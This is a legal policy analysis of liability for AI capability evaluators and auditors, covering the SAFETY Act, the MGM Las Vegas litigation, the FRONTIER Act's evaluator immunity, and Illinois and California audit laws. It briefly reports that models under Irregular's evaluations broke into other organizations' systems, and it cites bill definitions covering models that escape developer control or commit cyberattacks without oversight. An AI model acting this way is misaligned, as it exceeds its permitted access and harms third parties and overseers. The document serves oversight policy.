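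DHS's *SAFETY Act Metrics* page lists average review times over the previous 12 months and the number of applications that have been in review for 120 to 164 days and for more than 165 days. These cutoffs match the rules, which allow 30 days plus 90 days, or 120 in total, and a 45-day extension, which brings the total to 165. A review that long would rarely fit inside a developer's testing window, so an evaluator would need approval for its general method well before any particular job.

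Approvals now cover stadiums, security contractors and software. The Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018) reports that several National Football League and Major League Baseball stadiums had obtained Designations by 2018. DHS has also approved products that use AI. ZeroEyes, whose software looks for guns in security-camera footage, announced that it had moved from a trial-stage to a full Designation after showing DHS several years of testing. Biometric Update's *ROC Watch gets new liability protections with DHS DT&E designation* reports a trial-stage Designation for video software that recognizes faces, guns and license plates.

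These approvals show that sellers value the protection, but not how many would have stayed out of the market without it. DHS conceded in 2006 that it could not put a dollar value on the public benefit, and that the program might bring in more technologies that were less effective on average. It still tentatively concluded that the benefits would exceed the costs.

### The Las Vegas litigation

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into a music festival and killed 58 people. More than 4,400 claimants sued the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, an account by MGM's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson. ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* quotes Brian Finch, a Washington lawyer, who called the resulting dispute the first test of the SAFETY Act since Congress passed it 15 years earlier.

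MGM relied on the DHS Designation held by Contemporary Services Corporation, its security contractor at the festival. Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*, explains that MGM sued the victims in federal court on July 13, 2018, seeking a declaration that it was not liable. According to CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and litigation, the victims blamed MGM for poor training, emergency response, evacuation and exits at the concert. MGM argued that these were really complaints about the contractor's services, and that the SAFETY Act allowed lawsuits only against the seller of those services, not against a buyer like MGM. MGM also cited the Act when it moved victims' state-court suits to federal court.

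The theory's obvious weakness was that nobody had declared the shooting an act of terrorism. The SAFETY Act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack meets its definition of terrorism. The law firm Venable (2018) noted that DHS had not made that determination for any mass shooting, and questioned whether judges would think they could make it themselves. One of Venable's lawyers thought MGM should have sought the declaration first and then moved to dismiss the victims' claims. Finch told ABA Journal that MGM was "drawing far too broad of a circle".

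MGM's claim that a buyer cannot be sued had better support because DHS's rules adopt the same reading. The department reasoned that victims would otherwise sue the seller's customers and suppliers, who would then sue the seller, and that Congress could not have wanted more litigation. But the statute also requires the seller's insurance to protect its customers and suppliers "to the extent of their potential liability", which makes little sense if they have none. DHS responded by letting sellers leave customers and suppliers out of the policy. A court might follow the statutory text instead, especially since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

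No court decided the question. MGM announced a settlement of up to $800 million in October 2019, according to JD Supra, which publishes articles by law firms. MGM had non-legal reasons to settle, since it had been suing the survivors of a massacre, but the size of the settlement suggests that it did not consider its SAFETY Act defense secure.

### Could an evaluation count as an anti-terrorism service?

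Evaluators have a reasonable argument that the rules cover their work. After commenters complained that DHS seemed to be considering only physical products, the department added a list of services to its definition of technology, including "threat assessments, vulnerability studies, and other analyses relevant to homeland security". A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is an analysis of that kind. Petrone Risk (2026), a consulting firm, announced in July that DHS had approved its services, which include reviewing and assessing clients' physical security programs, so a business that sells assessments and advice can get protection.

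It also helps that the law covers sales to private customers, so an evaluator could qualify even if it worked only for AI developers.

However, the technology must have the specific purpose of preventing, detecting, identifying or deterring terrorism, or of limiting its harm. An evaluation of whether a model can help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons could meet that test, and so could some cyberattack evaluations. A test of whether a model deceives its users would be much harder to describe as an anti-terrorism service. An evaluator that runs all of these tests for a client would probably have to seek approval for some and do the rest without the Act's protection.

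The law also applies only when the technology was "deployed in defense against" the attack, or in response to or recovery from it. A guard at a stadium clearly meets that condition. An evaluator finishes its work before the developer releases the model, and the attack might happen a year later in a city neither had considered. The evaluator would argue that it tested the model to prevent such an attack. Victims would reply that the test defended no one in particular and ended long before the attack began. The evaluator may have the better argument, because threat assessments have been approved under the Act and presumably raise similar problems, but the statute does not settle the question.

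DHS would also want evidence that the evaluation works. ZeroEyes could show how often its software spotted a gun, but the field has not settled on methods for measuring how often an evaluator's tests expose dangerous capabilities. The trial-stage Designation looks like a better fit for now because it is meant for promising technology that still needs field testing. An evaluator might also struggle to prove that it would not do the work without protection, because several organizations already do. It could, however, cite the prediction by Brundage and colleagues that some auditors will turn down the highest-risk systems.

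### What would replace the act of terrorism?

Under existing law, an act of terrorism must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (with an exception for American aircraft and ships), and use or attempt to use methods designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The statute does not require a political motive. DHS counts financial harm and says an attack launched from abroad can qualify if people in the United States suffer the effects. The toxin attack in the example would probably qualify.

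The SAFETY Act would not cover most other claims against evaluators, because they don't arise from terrorism. A developer might sue over a false alarm or a leaked secret, or an investor might sue after relying on a mistaken report. The break-ins during Irregular's evaluations were accidents, so SAFETY Act approval would not have protected Irregular from claims by the organizations whose systems the models entered.

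Even after a deliberate attack, the evaluator would have to wait for the Secretary to declare an act of terrorism. DHS's rules let a lower official exercise every power under the law except this one, and the statute sets no deadline for using it. The Secretary might hesitate for reasons unrelated to the evaluator, so an insurer pricing the evaluator's policy would have to guess whether and when a declaration would come.

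An AI version of the SAFETY Act could let an official declare an "AI incident", but this would leave the same uncertainty about whether the official would make the declaration. Lawmakers could instead set a threshold, such as 50 deaths or $500 million in damage, that a court could apply without waiting for an official. Under the death threshold, an evaluator would have full liability for an attack that killed 49 people and limited liability for one that killed 50. That may be defensible if the aim is to keep evaluators solvent after a catastrophe, but it would be hard to justify to the families of the 49 victims.

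The simplest approach would be for the evaluation itself to trigger protection, which would cover any claim arising from an approved test. An evaluator would know whether it was protected before it started work, and the protection could extend to false alarms. But Congress would be limiting ordinary lawsuits as well as rare and uninsurable ones, a much larger step than it took with the SAFETY Act in 2002. The PREP Act, a 2005 law on vaccines and other medical countermeasures, offers a middle course in which the government declares in advance what it will protect.

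### Would the approval cover the method or the model?

If an evaluator applied, the approved technology would be its testing method, and DHS could adapt each part of the Certification review to that method. A method performs as intended if it catches dangerous models at the rate the evaluator claims, and it conforms to its specifications if staff follow the written protocol. To judge whether the method is safe to use, DHS could examine how the evaluator keeps a model inside the test environment, a check that would have been useful before Irregular's tests.

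The rules also allow DHS to designate a technical standard as a technology, or to issue a "block" approval for any qualified seller that uses a particular technology. Later applicants do not have to prove the technology's merits again, and DHS normally decides their applications within 60 days. Small evaluators could share one approved protocol instead of each paying to defend its own. But DHS issues block Designations only for technology with established performance standards or defined technical characteristics, which evaluators mostly lack.

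An approval could also outlast the test it covers. The biology test in the example was obsolete after two years, but a full Designation lasts at least five. An evaluator that kept using the old test would stay protected, because DHS's rules tie coverage to the description in the Designation, not to the state of the art. DHS could avoid this by approving a process instead of a named test. For example, the process could be to use the publisher's current version and retest after any close score.

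If DHS approved the model itself, the developer would be the seller and the evaluator would be one of its contractors. DHS's definition of "contractor" expressly includes an independent laboratory that tests or verifies an approved technology, and DHS reads the Act as barring victims from suing contractors. The evaluator would therefore get strong protection without applying, but that protection would depend on the developer getting and keeping the approval. This would give the evaluator a financial reason to want the model to pass.

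Most models probably don't qualify for this route anyway, because a general-purpose model does not have the specific purpose of preventing terrorism. Models also change quickly. A seller must notify DHS of a change that takes its technology outside the approved description, and the change counts as approved if DHS does not respond within 60 days. A developer might release several updates in that time.

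Approving the evaluator's method raises a different problem because it could shield the developer from some claims, as the Las Vegas litigation suggests. The developer would be the buyer of an approved service, as MGM was. If victims accused the developer of failing to test its model properly, it could argue that their complaint was really about the evaluator's work and that they could sue only the evaluator, whose liability is capped. A claim that the developer had built the model badly should survive, but the parties would dispute which kind of claim the victims had brought. The result could be the "liability gap" that Brundage and colleagues warn about. An AI version of the law could close the gap by stating that approval of an evaluator's method does not affect claims against the developer.

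### Proposals for an AI version

Bills or detailed proposals to extend the SAFETY Act itself to AI evaluators are hard to find. The AI companies that talk about the Act mostly sell security products and use the law as it stands. ROC's chief executive, B. Scott Swann, told Biometric Update that the Designation would ease customers' liability concerns when they decide what to buy. ZeroEyes goes further, claiming that its Designation "eliminates" its customers' liability to third parties for terrorist attacks while its software is in use. DHS reads the law the same way, but MGM never got a court to endorse that reading.

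An evaluator could apply to the existing program without new legislation. DHS offers consultations before a company applies, and it can issue a block approval on its own initiative. The strongest first application would be limited to tests for biological weapons. Only Congress could extend the protection to accidents, false alarms or attacks that the Secretary does not declare to be terrorism.

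## What would the FRONTIER Act's immunity for evaluators do?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a federal bill that would make certain licensed evaluators almost completely immune from lawsuits over an AI catastrophe. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The immunity would cover accidents as well as attacks. Unlike the SAFETY Act's protections, it would not depend on an official declaring an act of terrorism.

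Section 5(q) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) protects independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are evaluators licensed by the Department of Commerce, against "all claims for loss" connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model they assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence.

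A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given weapons help that was not publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

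### What would a licensed evaluator have to do?

Only a "very large frontier developer" would have to hire an IVO. This is a company that, with its affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Probably only a handful of companies qualify. The IVO would judge whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep the expected benefits of its models greater than their catastrophic risk. This job is much wider than capability evaluations, though it may include them.

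To get a license, an applicant would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and methods, how it would keep them current, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

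A licensed IVO would have to send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. A senior IVO official would sign each report and certify that it is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from an organization free of conflicts of interest. After the developer describes how it will fix any problems, the IVO would have seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. It would also have seven days to file a supplemental report if it concludes that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid.

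An IVO's most urgent duty would be to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a material misrepresentation or omission in a report or opinion, but sets no fine for doing so. The civil penalties in section 5, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply only to developers. An IVO could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day under a different section if it knowingly helped a developer violate an emergency order. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime, and an immunity from claims for loss should not block a prosecution.

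The main sanction for an IVO would be losing its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if it broke its duties under section 5. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards.

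That last ground does not require fault. An IVO could keep its license only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that made a wrongful clearance despite careful work would therefore lose its license just as a careless one would. This could discourage IVOs from admitting mistakes. If an IVO realized in March that its January report had missed a dangerous capability, it would have to file a supplemental report showing that the January failure was its own. The Under Secretary could avoid this problem by writing rules to protect IVOs that promptly correct themselves, although the bill's wording leaves little room for that.

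### The PREP Act's test of willful misconduct

The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, a 2005 law that protects people who make, distribute or administer vaccines and other countermeasures during a health emergency. The government relied on that law throughout the COVID-19 pandemic.

Under the PREP Act, an act or omission is willful misconduct only if the person

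- intended to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knew that there was no legal or factual justification; and
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that it was "highly probable that the harm will outweigh the benefit".

A plaintiff must prove all of these. Congress also required courts to treat the standard as harder to meet than recklessness or any form of negligence.

In a variation on the earlier example, a licensed IVO uses an obsolete biology test, skips a retest and clears a dangerous model, and the toxin attack seriously injures 60 people instead of 40. If the lead scientist had never heard of the newer test, the victims could recover nothing from the IVO. They would probably also lose if a colleague had warned her about the old test and she signed the report anyway. The warning may make her reckless, but it does not show that she was pursuing a wrongful purpose.

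The scientist who knew the model was over the threshold but reported the opposite to keep the client has a much weaker defense. Deceiving the government for money is a wrongful purpose, and she knew that the facts did not support her report. But the victims would still have to prove it was highly probable that the harm would outweigh the benefit. She might say that she put the chance of an attack at 2% and expected the model to be useful to millions of people. On that reading, there was a 98% chance of no attack, so the victims would lose even though she lied.

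A court could instead weigh the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. A 2% chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is an expected loss of 200 lives, while the benefit is arguably only that the developer could release the model a few weeks earlier, before it had added safeguards. The victims should win on this reading, and the bill's definition of acceptable risk mitigation considers both probability and magnitude. But "highly probable" is hard to reconcile with a 2% chance. The phrase suits cases where people will probably get hurt, such as when a manufacturer knowingly ships contaminated vaccine, rather than rare catastrophes. If Congress wants to keep liability for evaluators who lie, it should write its own definition.

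### Could an evaluator that followed the rules still be liable?

An IVO cannot have committed willful misconduct, "as a matter of law", if it acted consistently with its duties under section 5 and with all of the Under Secretary's applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations. This lets a judge decide the question without a jury.

The rule would not help an IVO that knowingly lied, because the ban on knowing misrepresentation is one of the duties it would have to meet. An honest IVO would probably win even without the rule, since it had no wrongful purpose. The rule is therefore more likely to shorten cases than to change who wins them.

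It may not always do even that. The IVO's official has to certify that the report is accurate and complete, and a report with a wrongful clearance is inaccurate. Victims could argue that any such report breaks the IVO's duties, however careful the work was. The IVO would respond that the official certifies only an honest professional judgment, but the bill doesn't say so. The Under Secretary's recommendations could cause a similar dispute. If they included a retest after close scores, an IVO that skipped it could not use the rule, but it would keep the underlying immunity unless the victims proved willful misconduct.

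The PREP Act has a comparable rule for people who administer countermeasures according to the government's directions. It also has a compensation program, which can pay for medical care, lost income and deaths without proof of fault. The FRONTIER Act has no such program and doesn't require IVOs to carry insurance, although the Under Secretary might be able to add that requirement to the licensing rules. Insurance would help victims little anyway, because the immunity bars their negligence claims and many insurers exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

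### What would a lawsuit look like?

Victims claiming willful misconduct would have to sue in federal court. On most other issues, the court would apply the law of the state where the misconduct happened, so an IVO based in Texas would usually be subject to Texas law even if every victim lived in New York. The bill does not cap damages or prohibit punitive damages, so an IVO that lost could owe far more than it could pay.

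The victims could not gather evidence from the IVO until it had a chance to file a motion to dismiss and the judge ruled on it. Federal judges can already pause evidence-gathering at this stage, but the bill would require them to. The pause would spare an honest IVO much of the expense of a lawsuit, but victims of a dishonest one would have to defeat the motion without seeing its emails.

They would have some other sources. Within 30 days of receiving an assessment report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. A criminal investigation might reveal more. But the bill exempts the government's copies of the reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, and the IVO would have to keep its own records for only five years after an assessment.

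An employee who reported the lie might therefore be the victims' best source, but the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The group's criticism is general, but the problem matters especially for this claim because so little evidence would be public.

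Some victims would probably still sue for negligence in state court, as happened under the PREP Act. In Saldana v. Glenhaven Healthcare (2022), a federal appeals court left a lawsuit by the family of a nursing home resident who died of COVID-19 in state court, partly because the PREP Act's federal claim covers only willful misconduct. An IVO could raise its immunity in state court and should normally win. But the FRONTIER Act's pause on evidence-gathering applies only to the federal claim, so the IVO would have to rely on the state judge to dismiss the case quickly.

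### Which claims would the immunity leave out?

The outcome would depend on the kind and size of the harm as much as on the evaluator's conduct.

| What happened | Does the immunity apply? | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| An IVO carelessly clears a model, and an attack seriously injures 60 people | Yes | No claim is available |
| An IVO lies about a model, and an attack seriously injures 60 people | Yes, except for willful misconduct | The full PREP Act test and causation, by clear and convincing evidence |
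| An IVO lies about a model, which causes $2 billion in property damage but hurts nobody | Yes | No claim is available |
| An IVO carelessly clears a model, and an attack seriously injures 40 people | Probably not | Duty, carelessness and causation |
| An IVO's false alarm costs the developer $200 million | No | Breach of contract or negligence |
| An unlicensed auditor does careless work, and an attack seriously injures 60 people | No | Duty, carelessness and causation |

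**Property damage.** The exception covers only death and serious physical injury. If a model destroyed $2 billion of hospital computer systems without hurting any patients, the hospitals could not recover damages from the IVO, even if they proved it had lied. The immunity would also bar investors' claims over the same catastrophe, and probably the developer's contract claims, because it covers "all claims for loss" that relate to the event. Evaluators don't need that much protection to work without fear of ruin. Lawmakers could keep the ban on negligence claims and still let property owners sue for fraud.

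An IVO would keep its immunity as long as it held a license at the time of the assessment, even if it did not act in good faith. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license obtained with a misleading plan, but the IVO would apparently stay immune for the work it had already done. The SAFETY Act, by contrast, has an exception for fraud in the application.

Another AI proposal has stricter conditions. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which U.S. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed in June, would exempt companies and other private organizations from antitrust law when they share information or help each other test AI for severe risks. Anyone claiming the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for an approved purpose. The exemption would not protect an evaluator from victims' negligence claims, but its good-faith condition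 could be adapted for IVOs. The drawback, as in the homeowners' association case, is that such a condition makes it harder to end a lawsuit early.

**Harm below the threshold.** The 40 victims in the original example are too few to meet the bill's definition of a catastrophe, so they could probably still sue for ordinary negligence. "Materialization" most naturally means that the catastrophe actually happened, though an IVO might argue that the immunity applies because the attack was related to a catastrophic risk the model posed. The same careless report could therefore bankrupt an IVO if it led to 40 injuries but leave it owing no damages if it led to 60. Intrusions like the ones during Irregular's evaluations would also fall outside the immunity unless they did enormous damage.

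This rule gives evaluators the most protection where liability is most likely to exceed their assets. That aim is defensible, but the rule also leaves victims of the worst events with the fewest people to sue. Those victims could still sue the developer under general state law, but if the IVO's favorable report helped the developer win, there would be another "liability gap".

The definition of catastrophic risk could also delay dismissal of a lawsuit. To be immune, an IVO would have to establish that the risk was foreseeable and material, and that any help the model gave with a weapon was not publicly available, which would also make the IVO look worse. Victims will usually have alleged these facts already, because they need to show that the model caused the harm. But a victim's lawyer could avoid alleging some of them by claiming, for example, that the IVO was careless about a model whose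 advice was easy to find online.

The immunity does not apply to a false alarm, because no catastrophe has materialized. If an IVO refers an imminent risk to the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then issue a renewable 90-day final order. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over 36 months averages about $139 million a month, so a 45-day order that stopped all its sales would cost it about $208 million in revenue.

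The developer would have trouble winning a lawsuit over that loss. The IVO would argue that federal law required the referral and that the Secretary made the decision. The developer may also have agreed to cap the IVO's liability. But section 5 doesn't guarantee an IVO these protections, and a developer with more bargaining power might refuse to give them.

As a result, the liability rules favor clearing a model. An IVO that wrongly says a model is safe is immune from negligence claims after a catastrophe, while one that wrongly says it is dangerous may have to defend a lawsuit from its own client. The threat of losing its license pushes an IVO the other way. Congress could correct the imbalance by protecting good-faith referrals, even when the risk turns out not to be real.

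**Other evaluators.** Under section 4(c), any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would not need a license, so it would not get the immunity. A very large developer would have both an auditor and an IVO. After a catastrophe, victims could not sue the IVO for negligence, so they would have good reason to sue the auditor.

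The bill also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess the risk that a model will cross their thresholds. This is the closest the bill comes to describing an ordinary capability evaluator, but it does not protect that work either.

A specialist might get some protection by working for an IVO, because the bill allows IVOs to subcontract parts of an assessment and a subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the IVO. But the provision's heading and the rest of that sentence concern the IVO's obligations, and the immunity refers only to a licensed organization. A biosecurity laboratory that runs one test for an IVO could therefore take on all of the IVO's obligations without getting its immunity.

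The same problem affects individuals. The PREP Act expressly protects the employees and agents of covered organizations, but section 5(q) protects "an IVO". Victims could argue that the scientist who signed the report is personally liable, even though her employer is immune. A court might extend the immunity to her to stop plaintiffs from getting around it, but Congress could settle the question by adding employees and agents to the section.

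The immunity may cover too much of a licensed IVO's work. Once an IVO has assessed a model, it is immune from "all claims" relating to a catastrophe involving that model, not only claims about the assessment. An IVO that also did the developer's compliance audit could therefore claim immunity for a careless audit, while an unlicensed auditor could not.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The FRONTIER Act came out of a much larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft's subjects ranged from federal research and cybersecurity to teacher training, and it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it by committee, and the FRONTIER Act contains the rules on catastrophic risk.

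The June draft already included IVOs, as the definitions in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* show. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues) lists mandatory third-party audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties among the Act's provisions. The FRONTIER Act kept the audits and penalties for developers but dropped the whistleblower protections. Without them, a claim for willful misconduct is less likely to succeed, because an employee who knows about a false report would have less protection if she came forward.

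The sponsors also narrowed the part of the draft that would override state laws. For three years, the draft would have blocked state rules on how companies build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act's override has no time limit, but it would block only new state obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave ordinary negligence law in place, so state courts could still hear claims against evaluators that fall outside the immunity.

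### What have supporters and critics said?

The immunity has attracted little public comment. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published by Trahan's office, describes the IVO's license, its access to the developer's records, the 72-hour referral, subcontracting, the ban on misrepresentation and the penalties for developers. It does not mention the immunity, which limits victims' rights to sue.

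Supporters have praised the auditing provisions in general terms. Nat Purser, director of US policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. She credited its "strong auditing provisions" and its narrower override of state law, but said she still wanted some improvements. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the bill better than the June draft, but objected to its override of state law and its lack of a whistleblower channel.

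The best argument for the immunity is that some auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, as Brundage and colleagues predict. A developer cannot comply with the FRONTIER Act unless an IVO agrees to work for it, so the bill needs enough evaluators to apply for licenses. But that argument supports limiting damages after an honest mistake, not making an IVO that lies immune from claims for property damage. Brundage and colleagues recommend a good-faith safe harbor that is much narrower than section 5(q).

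### Where does the bill stand?

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte told a broadband conference that he hoped for a November hearing and that the House might combine the pieces of the June draft for a December floor vote, as Saxena reported.

Those plans changed when Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human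 involvement.

Trahan published a summary of the new version on November 19 but had not released its text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). None of the reported changes concerns the immunity. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then revise section 5(q).

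The FRONTIER Act may face a competing bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. Such a bill would have to settle who pays when an evaluator is wrong. His existing AI Kill Switch Act concerns shutting down dangerous systems, and its reporting rules exclude incidents during structured testing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described other federal proposals in September, including a ban on superintelligent AI and federal guidelines for controlling AI agents, but no new rules on evaluators' liability.

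A federal law may take a while. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at a Washington panel on December 1, a Utah legislator said he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. The head of a privacy group also did not expect a bill to become law within a year.

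## What do state audit laws and bills say about auditors' liability?

While Congress considers immunity for licensed evaluators, Illinois and California have passed laws on AI audits that leave auditors open to ordinary lawsuits. An early New York bill and a vetoed California bill would have done the same. These texts differ mainly in whether the state could punish an auditor for bad work.

The state laws and bills all concern audits and mostly leave out capability evaluations. But the two can overlap, because an auditor sometimes has to judge whether a developer's statements about a model's capabilities are true.

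### Illinois requires audits but fines only developers

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

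Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although AI auditing has few such standards or practices. Auditors must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

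The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law that governs developers' safety frameworks, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its model is below the threshold for biological weapons, the auditor may have to decide whether the announcement is false, which could be impossible without a capability evaluation. The ban exempts developers' statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the auditor has no such protection for its own report.

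The fines apply only to developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor that knowingly signed a false report would not owe a fine under this law, although it could still face a fraud claim. The developer might be fined for the auditor's carelessness, because it can be fined for failing to have an audit performed "as required", and the attorney general could argue that a sloppy audit does not count. The developer would then probably try to recover the money from the auditor for breach of contract.

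A developer can also make it harder for an auditor to defend itself. To protect its secrets, it may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict taking notes or keeping copies. If someone sues three years later, the auditor may struggle to prove what it reviewed. The auditor's report would help, because it must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information it saw, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. But the law does not require anyone to keep the auditor's notes. A careful auditor would negotiate a contract term requiring the developer to keep everything it showed the auditor.

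Legislators argued more about who could be an auditor than about who could sue them. In May, John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from doing the audits, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments the following week clarified who could do an audit and what it should include, and Curran then became a cosponsor. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, still worried that the state would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgments.

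### Why a ban on private suits does not stop a negligence claim

SB 315 provides that nothing in it establishes "a private right of action associated with violations of this Act". A private right of action lets individuals sue over violations of a statute. Courts sometimes infer such a right when a statute doesn't mention one, and this clause prevents them from doing so.

The Illinois clause only prevents the law from creating a new claim. It doesn't block negligence suits, which rely on a general duty of care that judges developed over centuries. Legislators could have barred existing claims outright, as Congress did in the 2015 cybersecurity law. Instead, they specified that the law's duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

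Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to retest a model whenever its biology score falls just under the threshold, then skips a retest. The auditor never asks for the test records and reports that the developer has substantially complied. Eight months later, an attacker uses the model to make a toxin, and 40 people fall ill.

The victims could not sue the auditor for violating SB 315, but they could sue it for negligence. In that suit, they could cite the law's auditing standard as evidence of what a careful auditor would have done, since Illinois courts generally treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. The auditor would object that this restores the private enforcement that legislators ruled out. Even if the judge agreed, the victims could call an experienced auditor to testify that any competent auditor would have asked for the records.

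Victims who sue an auditor might still lose, because the law does not settle whether an auditor owes a duty of care to third parties. The victims would argue that the legislature required audits to protect the public, and that the auditor knew the developer had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor would reply that it worked for the developer and that the state chose to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

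Causation would be harder to prove than in the earlier example, where an evaluator cleared the model before release. An annual audit may take place months after release, so the victims would have to prove that an accurate report would have led the developer to fix or withdraw the model before the attack. The auditor could argue that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue might have preferred to pay the $1 million fine it was risking.

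An accounting firm would have more protection from lawsuits than a specialist AI auditor. A separate Illinois statute generally prevents non-clients from suing accountants over ordinary carelessness, unless the accountant knew that the client mainly wanted the work to benefit or influence the person suing. An accounting firm that hired AI safety experts could qualify as an auditor under SB 315 and would probably claim this protection, which would be unavailable to a nonprofit doing the same audit. Nothing suggests that legislators intended this difference, and it could steer audits toward accounting firms for reasons unrelated to their skill.

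### SB 1047 would have fined reckless auditors

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, had the most detailed rules on auditors' misconduct. The California Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The bill would have required annual audits, starting in 2026, for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Auditors would have had to follow best practices and regulations that a state agency would write by 2027. The bill would also have prohibited them from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report.

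The attorney general could have fined an auditor that broke these rules intentionally or with reckless disregard. In the example above, an auditor that forgot to request the test records would not have owed a fine, but one that noticed the missing retest and signed the report anyway probably would have. The bill's fault standard was much like those in the immunity statutes, but it applied to government fines and did not apply to private lawsuits.

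An auditor's fines could have reached $100,000 for a repeat violation and $10 million in total for related violations. The limit for an auditor's first violation is unclear, because the wording ties the $50,000 limit to a section about operators of computing clusters. The penalty clause also singles out violations of paragraph 6, which requires developers to publish the audit report, but the drafters presumably meant paragraph 7, which bans misrepresentations by auditors. This mistake would have mattered little, because an auditor that knowingly lied would still have been liable for an intentional violation.

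Besides fines, the attorney general could have sought monetary damages for "a violation of this chapter", and the bill did not limit that remedy to developers or to deliberate conduct. A merely careless auditor might therefore have owed damages but no fine. Like Illinois's law, the bill preserved existing remedies, so victims could also have sued for negligence.

Another clause would have voided any contract term that waived or hindered the enforcement of liability for violating the bill, or that shifted this liability to someone in exchange for access to a developer's products. The ban on shifting liability might have protected an auditor from having to indemnify the developer to get access to its model. But the ban on waiving or hindering enforcement could have voided the liability cap in the auditor's own contract, at least for violations of the bill.

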